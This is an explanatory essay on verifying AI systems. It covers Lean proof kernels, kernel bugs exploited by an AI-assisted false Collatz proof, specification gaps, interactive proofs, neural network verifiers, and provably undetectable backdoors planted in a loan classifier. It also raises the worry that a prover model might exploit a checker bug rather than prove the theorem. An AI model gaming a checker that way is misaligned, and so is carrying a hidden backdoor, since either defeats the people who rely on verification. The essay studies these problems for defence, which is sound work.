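Suppose a model finds a valid proof of some theorem once in a thousand attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one valid proof in *N* attempts is 1 − 0.999<sup>*N*</sup>, which is 95 per cent for 3,000 attempts and 99.995 per cent for 10,000. A majority vote would not help, because nearly all the attempts are wrong, but the proof assistant's kernel can pick out the valid one. A developer can therefore run as many attempts as it likes, even with a model that almost always fails, without making the accepted results less trustworthy.

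The argument requires a kernel that accepts no bad proofs. Suppose a checker accepts one bad proof in a million, at random. If a statement is false, every attempted proof of it is bad, and after a million attempts there is a 63 per cent chance that the checker has accepted at least one, so more search produces more false results. AI models used to grade other models' answers have this flaw, and so does a kernel with a bug that a prover can find.

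Finding proofs has become cheap. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. The same model then wrote a Lean proof of each. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that a system from the startup Axiom has in some cases produced a complete machine-checked proof for an open research problem on its own in about 24 hours.

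Checking a proof takes even less compute. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura reports that one of Lean's newer kernels checks all of Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, so the kernel checks about 25,000 lines a second. A proof also covers every case, whereas three million tests without a failure only put an upper bound on the failure rate.

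### The record in 2026

In May, according to Lean's timeline, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Nexus system had autonomously proved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September, an internal Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to *FLT* (2026), a post on Xena, the blog of a mathematician who had been working on his own formal proof of the theorem. In November, an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, appeared. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people rushed to check it with a kernel that Breitner had just created.

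On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, some with formal proofs and some without. The company withdrew three of them a day later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the faulty construction.

None of the three withdrawn papers had a machine-checked proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code, but the withdrawn ones did not. OpenAI had warned in its notes that results without formal proofs might contain mistakes, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

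The withdrawals are very weak evidence that formal proofs work. One error caused all three, and since 55 per cent of the papers had no Lean code, an error placed at random would have landed among the papers without it more often than not. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust the formal proofs.

Lean code attached to a paper may also prove less than the paper does. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more. Xena adds that nobody has yet run all the necessary tests on many of the other proofs, though it gives no reason to expect them to fail.

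The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, released on 26 October, came with a Lean proof. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of a set of two-position switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each. The task is to set the switches so that every rule has at least one of its three in the named position. With *n* switches, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible settings. The hypothesis was that every method of solving the puzzle needs time that grows exponentially with *n*, and OpenAI's model found one that doesn't.

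OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the outside review, and he recruited the two computer scientists who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. One of them, Russell Impagliazzo, called the first version "completely unreadable", according to Xu (2026) in *China Science Daily*, and the team produced a clearer one before publication. OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, describes such manuscripts as "raw research data". A kernel can certify an argument that no person can follow, so people may not understand a proof even after it has been checked.

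Independent checking can also require a lot of hardware. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to more than 13 million lines. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at it, his own machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so he still relied on Anthropic's computer, though not on its word. Anyone with a similar machine can repeat the check, so the obstacle is cost, which is rising. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says that the current way of running outside kernels does not scale to such sizes.

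### When the checker has a bug

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, but it was wrong. It exploited a bug in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions, which let an invalid expression escape checking. Three days later another researcher reduced the exploit to a short proof of "False", from which every statement follows. De Moura's team had a fix one hour after that report.

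A second kernel, nanoda, written independently by Chris Bailey in another programming language, also accepted the false proof. De Moura explains that nanoda checked the expression that Lean's kernel had missed, but the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug. The false proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

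In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) takes the episode as a reason to doubt that second kernels are worth the effort. Paulson, a veteran developer of proof assistants, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got past a main kernel. De Moura has a partial answer. Shortly after the Collatz episode, a cybersecurity AI system from OpenAI found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But people were searching for bugs at the time, so this is not quite the kind of case Paulson asked for.

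AI makes such bugs easier for both attackers and defenders to find. Lean's reference manual (2026) credits the discovery of another kernel bug, fixed on 22 July, to a researcher who used GPT-5.6 Sol. Breitner describes the worry that a model told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug if that is easier than writing the proof. He has not yet seen a model do this without being explicitly asked.

Breitner's own remedy was a kernel called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that it can never accept a proof of "False". Anthropic's Claude models wrote the kernel and the consistency proof under his close supervision. If that proof is sound, it rules out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz episode. However, the argument is slightly circular because Lean's original kernel checked the proof, and faults could remain in the software that turns con-leche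 into a running program. Breitner therefore made a version in a second programming language, because the same fault is unlikely to affect both.

This is a good example of compute improving the checker as well as the prover. Models found the bugs, then helped build a better kernel, and outsiders can run that kernel without trusting the models. It worked because "accepts no false proof" is a property people can state precisely.

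### The gap between the statement and its meaning

Even a flawless kernel establishes only that the formal statement holds. It cannot check whether the statement matches what people meant.

Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes the specification "each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it". An AI model returns a program with a formal proof that it meets the specification. Given the list 3, 1, 2, the program returns an empty list. The program is useless, but the proof is valid because an empty list contains no number smaller than the one before it.

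The programmer has to add that every number appears in the output exactly as often as in the input. For plain numbers, the two conditions allow only one output for each input. Loan applications sorted by amount can have more than one valid output, because two applicants may ask for the same sum and the specification doesn't determine which comes first. If the lender expects the earlier application to come first, the lender has to specify that. The lender would also have to add a limit on running time, since a program that takes far too long to sort the list still meets both conditions.

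An error that makes a formal statement false is easier to notice than one that makes it too weak. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> is not equal to *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A sound kernel will reject any attempted proof, and the failure will probably lead someone to the mistake. The sorting specification is too weak, so it is easy to prove and nothing draws attention to the problem. The risk of missing an error is greater if the same model writes both the statement and the proof, as Axiom's system does when it receives a problem in ordinary language.

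A human expert can usually check whether a short formal statement matches the intended claim. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound on running time than OpenAI's paper gives. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). He also calculated that the main algorithm tries every possible setting unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>10,000,000,000</sup> switches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The theorem is true and means what OpenAI intended, but the algorithm doesn't help with practical problems such as scheduling.

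Other statements are too long to check with a quick reading. Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Xena reports that the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and that no one is known to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a mistake would probably have made the theorem false. This evidence is reasonable but informal, and it wouldn't reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

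Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn against calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They favour a large, coordinated effort but think a bad one would probably do lasting damage. Wrong definitions are an obvious way this could happen, because every later theorem that uses one inherits the error while still passing the proof checker's kernel.

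False assumptions can cause the same trouble. A footnote in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* cites a proof that a geometric problem takes quadratic time if a strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The October result showed that this version is false. The proof may still be valid, but it no longer gives any reason to think that the problem takes quadratic time.

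### Proofs about software

Programs are precise enough for Lean to check proofs about them, as it does for proofs about numbers. In slides from March 2026, de Moura reports that a general-purpose AI with no special training in proving theorems converted the compression library zlib to Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input, which testing could not have shown.

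Here too, the value depends on the specification. A natural requirement for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged meets this requirement but compresses nothing. People usually notice such a failure when they use the program, but a missing security requirement may stay hidden until someone exploits it.

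Most software has no complete specification. *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (Leangineering, 2026) describes a full web application written in Lean, with a server, a database and pages for users. The application passes the official tests, and Lean checks a few proved properties every time the code builds, but the rest is ordinary engineering. The developer says such an application can be "partly" correct by construction.

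Proofs could also cover the software around an AI model. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. The lender could usefully apply proofs to the code that controls who can change the agent and the code that records its decisions. A proof might show that no decision reaches a customer without an entry in the log, which an auditor would value even without being able to see how the agent works. It would not show whether the decision was right, and proving things about the network itself is much harder.

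### Interactive proofs

A Lean proof is a fixed document that the checker reads from beginning to end. In an interactive proof, the checker asks questions instead. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) gives the standard definition, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited power that a claim is true. The verifier picks its questions partly at random, so the prover can't prepare answers that cover up a false claim.

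A classic method uses random questions to check a matrix product with less work than computing it. Suppose someone claims that *C* is the product of two matrices *A* and *B*, each with 10,000 rows and columns. Multiplying them by the textbook method takes about 10<sup>12</sup> multiplications. The verifier instead picks a random list *r* of 10,000 zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> operations. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. After 40 rounds with fresh random lists, the probability that a wrong *C* has passed every round is at most 1 in 2<sup>40</sup>, or about one in a trillion. All 40 rounds together take about an eightieth of the work of the textbook method.

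Verification becomes far faster with two provers that cannot communicate. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes checking the provers against each other, like suspects in separate rooms. A verifier can check any computation of *T* steps in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of *T*, plus slightly more than the time needed to read the input. The base-2 logarithm of a billion billion is only about 60. Blockchains such as Ethereum use proof systems that grew out of this work.

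Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum brought the idea to machine learning in *Models that prove their own correctness* (2024). They train a model to give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier, *V*, that the answer is right. Two separate guarantees apply:

- **Soundness.** For every input *x*, every incorrect answer *y* and every prover *P*\*, however powerful or dishonest, the probability that *V* accepts *y* is at most *s*. The probability is over *V*'s own random choices.
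- **Self-proving.** For an input drawn at random from a stated distribution, the probability that the trained model gives an answer and convinces *V* of it is at least *β*.

Soundness holds for each input separately and doesn't depend on training, so it still holds after an update to the model, a change in the applicants or an attack. The self-proving guarantee holds only on average over one distribution of inputs. If conditions change, the model may fail to prove many of its answers, leaving the user with fewer usable ones, but wrong answers are no more likely to pass the check. More training compute can raise *β*, but the model's size and honesty don't affect *s*.

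The number *s* limits the chance that *V* accepts a given wrong answer, not the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a model gives only wrong answers, every answer that *V* accepts is wrong, although *V* accepts very few. Repeating the check *k* times with fresh random choices lowers the limit to *s*<sup>*k*</sup>, so a user can make it as small as necessary with little extra computation.

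Amit and colleagues' main experiment was on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18, and the model proves it by also supplying 4 and −5. The verifier confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide that combination, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The check involves no chance, so *s* is zero. A model that answered 9 could not find such a pair, because every combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

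Researchers have since aimed such methods at AI oversight, for example in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) and *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026). A proof of proximity lets a verifier become confident that data is close to having some property after reading only a small part of it. That could help an evaluator who can't inspect every result of a large test. But the verifier still needs an exact definition of the property, just as the divisor example needs an exact definition of a right answer.

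### Which tasks have such checkers

An AI's answer can be checked without trusting the AI if people can define a correct answer precisely and a program can confirm it from evidence that the model supplies. This does not depend on how hard the task is for the model. For example, a program could check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though finding one would be very hard, but there is no equivalent check for whether a refusal letter is polite.

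| Task | What software can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theorem | Every step of the formal proof | Whether the formal statement matches the intended one |
| Program with a formal specification | That it meets the specification on every input | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Long, exact calculation | That the result is correct | Whether it was the right calculation to make |
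| Loan decision under written rules | That the decision follows from the recorded facts | Whether the facts are true |
| Forecast of default, or an honest explanation | Very little when the decision is made | Almost everything the lender wants to know |

The lender could use the fourth row. Suppose it has a rule that repayments may not exceed 40 per cent of income. The agent could list the income and repayments it found in the file along with its decision, and a short program could check the arithmetic and the rule for all 10,000 daily applications in seconds. A seller could update the agent often without weakening that check. People would then only have to check that the listed facts match the documents and that the documents are genuine.

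*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* questions how far formal guarantees can extend into the physical world. Structural engineers already model the forces on a bridge and estimate tolerances, but the essay notes that proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI go far beyond this by adding a formal specification of safety. A proof that a system meets this specification would apply to a model of the world, and someone would still have to observe whether the real world behaves like the model. The lender has the same problem with a forged payslip. A program can prove that an income of £3,000 satisfies the rule, but only the employer or the bank can confirm that the applicant earns it.

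## Can a neural network itself be proved trustworthy?

Checking each answer works only when people can say exactly what makes an answer right. For the rest of the agent's work, such as judging how likely an applicant is to repay, the lender would want a guarantee about the neural network itself. Researchers can prove statements about some networks, but most are small image classifiers and controllers, far simpler than a language model that reads payslips.

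### What a guarantee says

Suppose the lender uses a small network that takes a few numbers, such as income, debts and the amount requested, and outputs a score. A formal guarantee about this network has the form "for every input *x* in the set *X*, the output *f*(*x*) has a certain property". *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes local robustness as the most widely studied property. It means that no small change to a given input alters the network's answer. For the lender, it could mean that an applicant who earns £3,000 would get the same decision at any income from £2,990 to £3,010. Monotonicity is another useful property. If two applicants differ only in income, the one who earns more should never get the lower score.

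A program called a verifier searches a set of inputs for a counterexample to a stated property of the network. If it finds one, the property is false. If it proves that there is none, the property holds for every input in the set, however rare. People choose the set, and the proof does not cover inputs outside it.

### How bound propagation works

Most leading verifiers rely on bound propagation, which calculates limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer, from limits on the inputs. Take a network with two neurons, adapted from an example of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's. The inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> can each be anything from −1 to 1. Each neuron computes a sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative:

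*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) and *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>).

The network's output is *z* = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>, and someone wants to prove that *z* never exceeds 2.5.

The method that takes the least compute uses intervals. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so both neurons output at most 2, and *z* is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The first neuron reaches 2 only when *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1, and the second only when *x*<sub>2</sub> is −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. The interval method misses this because it bounds each neuron separately.

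A better method, CROWN, bounds each neuron's output with straight lines. For a sum *s* between −2 and 2, the output is never above *s*/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons' upper lines cancels the *x*<sub>2</sub> terms and gives *z* ≤ *x*<sub>1</sub> + 2, so *z* is at most 3, which is still not a tight enough bound.

The verifier then splits the problem into cases. If both sums are positive, *z* = 2*x*<sub>1</sub>, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, *z* equals that sum, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, *z* is zero. The true maximum is therefore 2, and the claim holds.

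Two neurons produce four cases, but *n* neurons can produce 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Verifiers therefore calculate bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose. If they run out of time, they return "unknown". A correctly written verifier never reports a proof of a false property.

Loose bounds get much looser as a network gets deeper. One version of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's verifier saves memory by using the interval method for some of the middle layers. In networks with four layers of 256 neurons, its final bounds differed from the full method's by 2 to 6 units. With six layers, they differed by more than 700. These bounds were still valid, but so wide that they prove almost nothing.

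More compute for checking can help, and the main constraint is memory on the graphics processors (GPUs). Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network's weights across two GPUs, which cut peak memory use by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks without changing the bounds.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The best evidence about current tools comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of them, meaning it found either a proof or a counterexample.

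| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Suitable advice for ranges of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for a whole region around a sentence and its rewordings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label when between one and all of the pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 |
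| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | Same label when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |

The collision-avoidance problems show how much the tools have improved. When researchers first posed them, some took days to solve, and attempts at others never finished. In 2026 the winner solved them all within a limit of about two minutes each.

Of the examples here, the sentence classifiers most closely resemble the lender's problem. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies those numbers. The verifier checks only the small network. It found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 claims, so most of the hoped-for guarantees were false. Some of those counterexamples may be combinations of numbers that no real sentence produces.

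Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify. The ones in the competition have two or three layers and recognise only about 60 per cent of images correctly. They have about a two-thousandth of VGG16's parameters, yet the winner solved a smaller share of the transformer problems than of the VGG16 problems. The comparison is a little unfair because the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the easiest cases. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, ACT gave wrong answers on other benchmarks, and this one might not expose false proofs because its designers had also removed cases with known counterexamples.

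Verifiers are software and have bugs too. In the competition's main track, the winner had one answer marked incorrect and the fourth-placed tool had 94. In the long run, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, much as Lean's kernel checks mathematical proofs.

A larger neural network can be harder to certify, as one benchmark of image classifiers shows. It compares standard and wider versions of networks trained with a method that makes them easier to verify. In the pair tested against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, the wider network had higher ordinary accuracy, at 85.4 per cent compared with 83.5. But the share of images on which the verifier could prove the answer both correct and stable fell from 66.0 to 60.3 per cent. The share on which it ran out of time rose from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent, which could account for the whole drop. The wider network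 may therefore have been just as robust, even though less of that robustness could be proved. In two other pairs of networks, the certified share changed by less than a percentage point, so this one case does not establish a general rule.

The competition also offers some support for the joint view. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and none of its answers were marked incorrect. A more capable model had helped produce a better checker, which anyone can download.

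### Language models

Work on language models has produced weaker guarantees. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces the blocks of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, with simplified versions and measures the error that each replacement introduces. A theorem checked in Lean shows that if no block amplifies differences in its input, the total error is at most the sum of the blocks' errors. *BlockCert* could not prove that condition for all inputs, so it assumes it. It also measured the errors only on sample prompts, and it explicitly makes no claim about all possible inputs.

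Choosing the right set of inputs is also harder for language. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove what individual parts of a transformer do across a set of similar inputs. In BERT-tiny, a very small model, two parts looked identical when the set included every small numerical change to a sentence, but they could be told apart when the set was built from actual paraphrases. A lender that wants its agent to treat reworded applications alike would need a set of paraphrases, and someone would have to decide which rewordings to include.

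### How hard verification is in the worst case

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025) studies how the difficulty grows. A network like the one in the two-neuron example divides its inputs into regions and follows a linear formula within each. A brute-force verifier examines every region. With *d* inputs, ℓ layers and *n* neurons in each hidden layer, the number of regions can grow like *n*<sup>(ℓ−1)*d*</sup>. For five inputs and 100 neurons per layer, that is around 10<sup>10</sup> regions with one hidden layer and 10<sup>20</sup> with two.

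Froese and colleagues proved that brute force is essentially the best method if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. They revised the paper in September 2026, and OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis a month later, so their proof no longer supports that conclusion about brute force. Much faster methods may exist, but the refutation doesn't provide one.

An older result, that verification is NP-hard, still stands because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis. A method that solved every case in polynomial time could also be used to solve 3-SAT and thousands of other problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the competition shows that verifiers can often solve the cases people care about. A lender, for example, needs only a verifier that works on its own network.

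### Shorter proofs through understanding

Robustness proofs usually cover small regions around particular inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all its inputs. It uses mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights what algorithm the network has learned.

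Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The obvious way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64<sup>4</sup> sequences, about 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy but would be infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs 1,000 tokens long allow about 10<sup>4,699</sup> sequences.

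Gross and colleagues then looked inside the models and found a simple algorithm. The model puts about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. This allowed a shorter proof, which checks simple sequences made only of the largest number, the last number and one other, and reuses many of the calculations. If the model is right on these, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that combine them.

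| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92 per cent |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3 per cent |
| Also group similar cases and assume the worst in each group | 2 million | 70.2 per cent |
| Approximate one part of the model, with crude error estimates | 2 million | 0.0003 per cent |

The models are the same in every row, and only the guarantee changes. The second proof takes about four million times less compute than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. After that, the guarantee weakens quickly. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter when the simplified description was closer to what the model did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations of networks. A good explanation should lead to a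 short proof with a tight guarantee.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. A network contains many small irregularities that serve no apparent purpose. In practice they mostly cancel out, but anyone writing a proof must assume that they combine in the worst way unless they can show otherwise. For some proofs about these one-layer models, the assumed error was already orders of magnitude larger than the real one. The problem could well become much worse over dozens of layers. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

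The trade-off supports the weak separation view. Compute can replace understanding in a tiny model because a program can try every input. For a large model, someone has to explain how it works before a proof becomes computationally feasible, and more training compute does not provide that explanation.

### A fault that the test data never triggers

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove that certain kinds of evidence can't establish trustworthiness. They consider every measure that someone can calculate from a fixed distribution of test inputs, the right answers and the model's outputs, including accuracy and calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its success rate). They prove that two models can agree on all of these measures even though they rely on different features of the input and one does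 much worse in use.

To prove this, suppose that the application form has a field for loans that come through a broker, and that the field is blank in all of the lender's 20,000 past files. One model ignores the field, and a second is identical except that it gives the field a large weight. Both produce exactly the same outputs on every past file, so no statistic computed from those outputs can tell them apart. Once brokers start sending in applications, the second model approves loans that it should refuse. Shakhovska and colleagues add that the result nearly holds when the field varies slightly in the test data. In their simulations, a small variation changed the standard measures very little, even though the models relied on quite different features.

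They conclude that detecting this kind of failure requires access to a model's internals, and that a regulator or buyer who can't see them should arrange an audit at the seller's premises or have the weights held in escrow. This conclusion goes beyond the theorem, which covers only inputs drawn from the test distribution. A tester can also invent inputs. The lender could fill in the broker field on some old files and see whether the decisions change, without seeing the weights. A verifier could also prove that no value of the field ever changes a decision.

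The theorem rules out certifying a model for new conditions based only on its results under old ones, but not certifying it for a restricted domain. If the certificate covers only applications with a blank broker field, both models qualify, and the lender can enforce that limit by sending every other application to a person.

### Faults that a seller hides on purpose

Inventing inputs doesn't help against a seller who has used cryptography to hide a fault. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example very close to the lender's, in which a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company builds in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it very slightly. The company could then sell approvals by telling customers which details to alter.

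The paper proves two versions of the result:

- **Testers who can only run the model.** A dishonest developer can add a backdoor to any classifier in such a way that no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- **Testers who can also read the weights and training data.** For two simple training methods, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from an honest one. The developer follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers that it uses. The proof for one method assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. The proof for the other relies on the difficulty of finding a planted pattern in random data.

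A test is "efficient" if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. The tester can use a lot of compute, but adding more will not help once the secret key is long enough.

Cryptographic results from late 2026 are related to these assumptions but don't overturn them. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) found that the algorithm does not break the US standard for lattice-based signatures. The first version of the theorem needs only one secure signature scheme. The second version's lattice assumption is about general lattices, which the algorithm doesn't cover. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't settle these assumptions either, because an algorithm can run faster than exponential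 time and still be far too slow to count as efficient.

The theorem means that a buyer can't rule out a backdoor in an arbitrary model from a dishonest seller by inspecting it. The lender could ask for a proof of training, like the one Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed, but it would miss the second kind of backdoor if the seller chose the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues say that the lender would have to supply those numbers, or the seller would have to prove that it drew them fairly. They also consider adding random noise to each loan application, which can disable a backdoor if the lender knows how large the secret changes are. Further training by the lender may not help, because some of these backdoors survive it.

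Formal verification offers a way around the theorem. If a sound verifier proves that no small change to an application can alter the decision, then no backdoor can work through changes that small. The theorem implies that an efficient verifier will almost always fail on honest networks from the two training methods, because otherwise its failure on the backdoored versions would distinguish them from the honest ones. But the lender can require a network that the verifier is able to certify, which makes the seller responsible for producing one.

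The stronger version of the theorem also covers only those two training methods, neither of which resembles the training of a large language model. So inspecting a network's internals may still reveal many real backdoors, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) makes a more sweeping claim. It proves that, under strict definitions, no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, although it may say "don't know". A trusted system is one that people assume is accurate. A system reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving each problem that a person can provably solve.

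In the simplest version of the proof, the system's task is to determine whether a computer program will eventually stop. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that queries the system about the program itself. If the system answers that the program stops, the program runs forever. If the system answers anything else, the program stops at once.

An accurate system can't answer that the program stops, because giving that answer would make it false. So the program does stop. People who trust the system can follow this reasoning to the right answer, which the system can never give, so by definition the system does not reason at human level. The argument adapts Gödel's and Turing's work in the 1930s on the limits of proof and computation. Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to planning and to finding paths through networks.

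This result holds for any amount of compute, but it shows only that an accurate system must leave some questions unanswered. It doesn't rule out such a system earning trust, so it isn't the impossibility proof that the strong separation view needs. The proof uses a question designed so that the system can't answer it correctly. A loan agent would still be excellent if it were always right except when it said "don't know" about a program that refers to itself. A second system that assumed the first was accurate could answer that question, though it would have to leave others unanswered.

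Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions can avoid the result and may be good enough for many practical uses. Not all of them avoid it, since Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a similar limit for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers. In practice, the theorem mainly rules out promising that a system will always be right and will also answer every question people can work out. The natural remedy is to restrict the domain and let the system decline to answer outside it.

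### Building systems to be verifiable

The most ambitious response is to design AI systems to be verifiable, instead of trying to certify whatever training produces. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building them around three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, so the world model doesn't have to predict everything exactly.

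Small versions already exist. One benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns a neural network controller that flies a simulated drone. The world model is a second network that approximates the drone's physics, and the property to be proved is that the controller keeps the drone stable. The winning verifier settled all 80 problems, proving the property in 68 and finding counterexamples in the other 12.

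The example also illustrates the critics' main objection, that a world model can differ from the world. The 68 proofs concern only the approximate drone, so they no longer apply if a gust of wind moves the real one in a way the second network never learned. Engineers can measure a drone thoroughly in a laboratory, but nobody has a comparable model of how people will respond to a persuasive chatbot, or a mathematical definition of the harm it might do to them. The approach therefore looks strong for narrow control tasks but very speculative for general-purpose AI.

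Systems built for verification may also perform worse. In the competition's certified-training benchmark, the standard network that had to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel recognised 83.5 per cent of images. The one that had to withstand changes of 8/255 recognised only 57.2 per cent, and the verifier could certify its answers on 35.5 per cent. Both had the same basic design, so requiring a stronger guarantee seems to have reduced accuracy considerably.

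The lender could still build a modest version in which a language model reads the documents and fills in perhaps ten numbers, and a small network makes the decision from those numbers alone. Current verifiers can easily handle a network of that size. The lender could prove that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal and that tiny changes to the amount requested don't reverse a decision. It could repeat the proofs after every update, probably within minutes. The proofs would not cover the language model's reading of the documents.

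## Could any test certify that a model understands?

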